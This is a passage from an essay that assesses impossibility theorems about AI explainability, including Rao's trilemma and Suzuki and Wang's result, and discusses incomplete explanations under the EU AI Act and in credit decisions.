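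The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs *f* and *g* disagree on, or which ones. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay for people who assess the safety of AI systems, describes a model that classifies retinal scans. A simple explanation might be wrong only for combinations of measurements that no eye could have, which a doctor could safely ignore. The essay adds that this holds only while the model receives the same kinds of input, because a new scanner or a new group of patients could produce scans on which *f* and *g* disagree.

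Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. This trilemma is weaker than it sounds because its proof relies on worst-case error, in which one disagreement on any input counts in full. An explanation that gives the wrong verdict on one input in a billion has the largest possible worst-case error, but most people would call its average error negligible.

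Rao's theorem starts with a complex model, so a developer could respond by building a simpler one that does the same job, as Rudin recommends. Suzuki and Wang show that this does not help if the job's correct answers are themselves complex enough, because any complete explanation of an accurate system must then be long, whether that system is a neural network or a printed list. However, Rao's framework allows for approximate explanations, while Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work.

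### Planning for incomplete explanations

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application, and that governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The first recommendation is sound, but it hardly depends on the theorem, since the school secretary never wanted a complete account of the spam filter, even though one fits on a single line.

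Many rules already allow incomplete explanations. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act only requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which is much less than a complete account. This weakens Rao's suggestion that the article may be contradictory because it requires transparency from accurate, complex systems. In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula would not satisfy the duty to explain.

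The second recommendation is riskier because of how Suzuki and Wang word it. In the abstract they call explanations "always incomplete", but in the introduction they tell institutions to expect that explanations will "continue to be unfaithful". A company could quote the second phrase to excuse a false explanation, but the theorem doesn't support that excuse. TikTok's explanations would have been shorter and more accurate without the false reason about comments.

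If an explanation has to leave things out, someone must decide what to omit, and a lender should not make that choice alone. Rao proposes that regulators set separate requirements for each purpose: which inputs the explanation must cover, how much error is tolerable, what form it may take and how complex it may be. For the credit applicant who wants to know whether paying her unpaid bill would be enough, the relevant inputs are her own details with the bill paid and unpaid. The explanation must give the correct outcome for both, which it can do in one sentence.

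*The Explainability Trilemma* recommends that organisations also record which inputs they assumed when testing an explanation, and monitor whether those assumptions still hold. If the lender changes its formula, for example, it would have to check again whether paying the bill is enough before sending that sentence to anyone else.
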